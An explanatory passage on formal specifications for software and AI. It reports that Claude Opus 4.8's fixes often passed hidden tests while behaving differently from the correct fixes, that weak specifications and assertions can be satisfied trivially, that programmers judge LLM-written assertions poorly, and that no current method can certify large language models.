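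*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 500 real software issues. In one issue, a user complains that a chart's axis does not adjust to fit the whole histogram. A weak specification might require only that the chart's frame contain every point, but an enormous frame would satisfy that. The researchers' specification also requires each side of the frame to touch a point.

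The results support using formal specifications, provided that the specifications are correct. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the projects' hidden tests on 85.0% of the issues, but that figure fell to 58.2% when auditors searched for inputs on which its fixes behaved differently from the correct ones. With a correct formal specification, Claude passed the hidden tests on 94.0% to 96.2% of the issues, depending on the verification system, and nearly all of those fixes also passed formal verification.

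Claude gained almost nothing from writing the specification itself, passing the tests on 83.8% to 85.6% of the issues. In a separate test, three language models audited specifications that Claude had written from the issue and the existing code. Only 46.0%, 60.0% and 61.4% passed in the three verification systems. The most common fault, found in 37% to 52% of cases, was that the specification did not constrain some of the required behaviour.

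The bank would have this problem if its network also set the size of each loan but its specification covered only approvals. The proof could then succeed even if the network offered every approved applicant ten times the amount they requested.

The auditors were language models, so their verdicts are not proofs. Models newer than Claude Opus 4.8 may also write better specifications. But Ma and colleagues argue more generally that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language. A person or a model has to judge whether it does.

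People are not very good at judging whether a specification is correct. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 programmers short functions with assertions, which are statements that should be true whenever the function works correctly. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones only 49% of the time. They were about equally confident in both cases.

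One of the paper's examples is a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The assertion requires that if the function returns true, the list contains two unequal numbers that are close enough. For a list containing 2 twice, the function should return true, but the assertion would wrongly reject that result because the numbers are equal. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns false.

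Explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit. Programmers judged less accurately with poor explanations than with good ones, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the study is mainly evidence about the people doing the checking. It weakens the premise that people can check a specification, since people who can read one may still miss its errors.

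### The distance from large language models

No existing method can tie a full behaviour document to a large trained language model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not certify any transformers. Tracr produces transformers, but only from programs that people can write in RASP, and nobody knows how to write a program for everything a chatbot does, which is largely why developers train language models instead. Verifiers work on trained networks, but only on much smaller ones and only for properties that people can express as numerical conditions.

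Certifying small parts of a larger system is more realistic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that their networks could be useful in models that mix learned and exact parts, although they concede that an ordinary program is simpler for a standalone rule. For example, an AI assistant could hand every tax calculation to a certified component. An auditor would then know that the calculations follow the stated tax schedule, but would still need to investigate the learned part to find out what the assistant is trying to achieve with the results.
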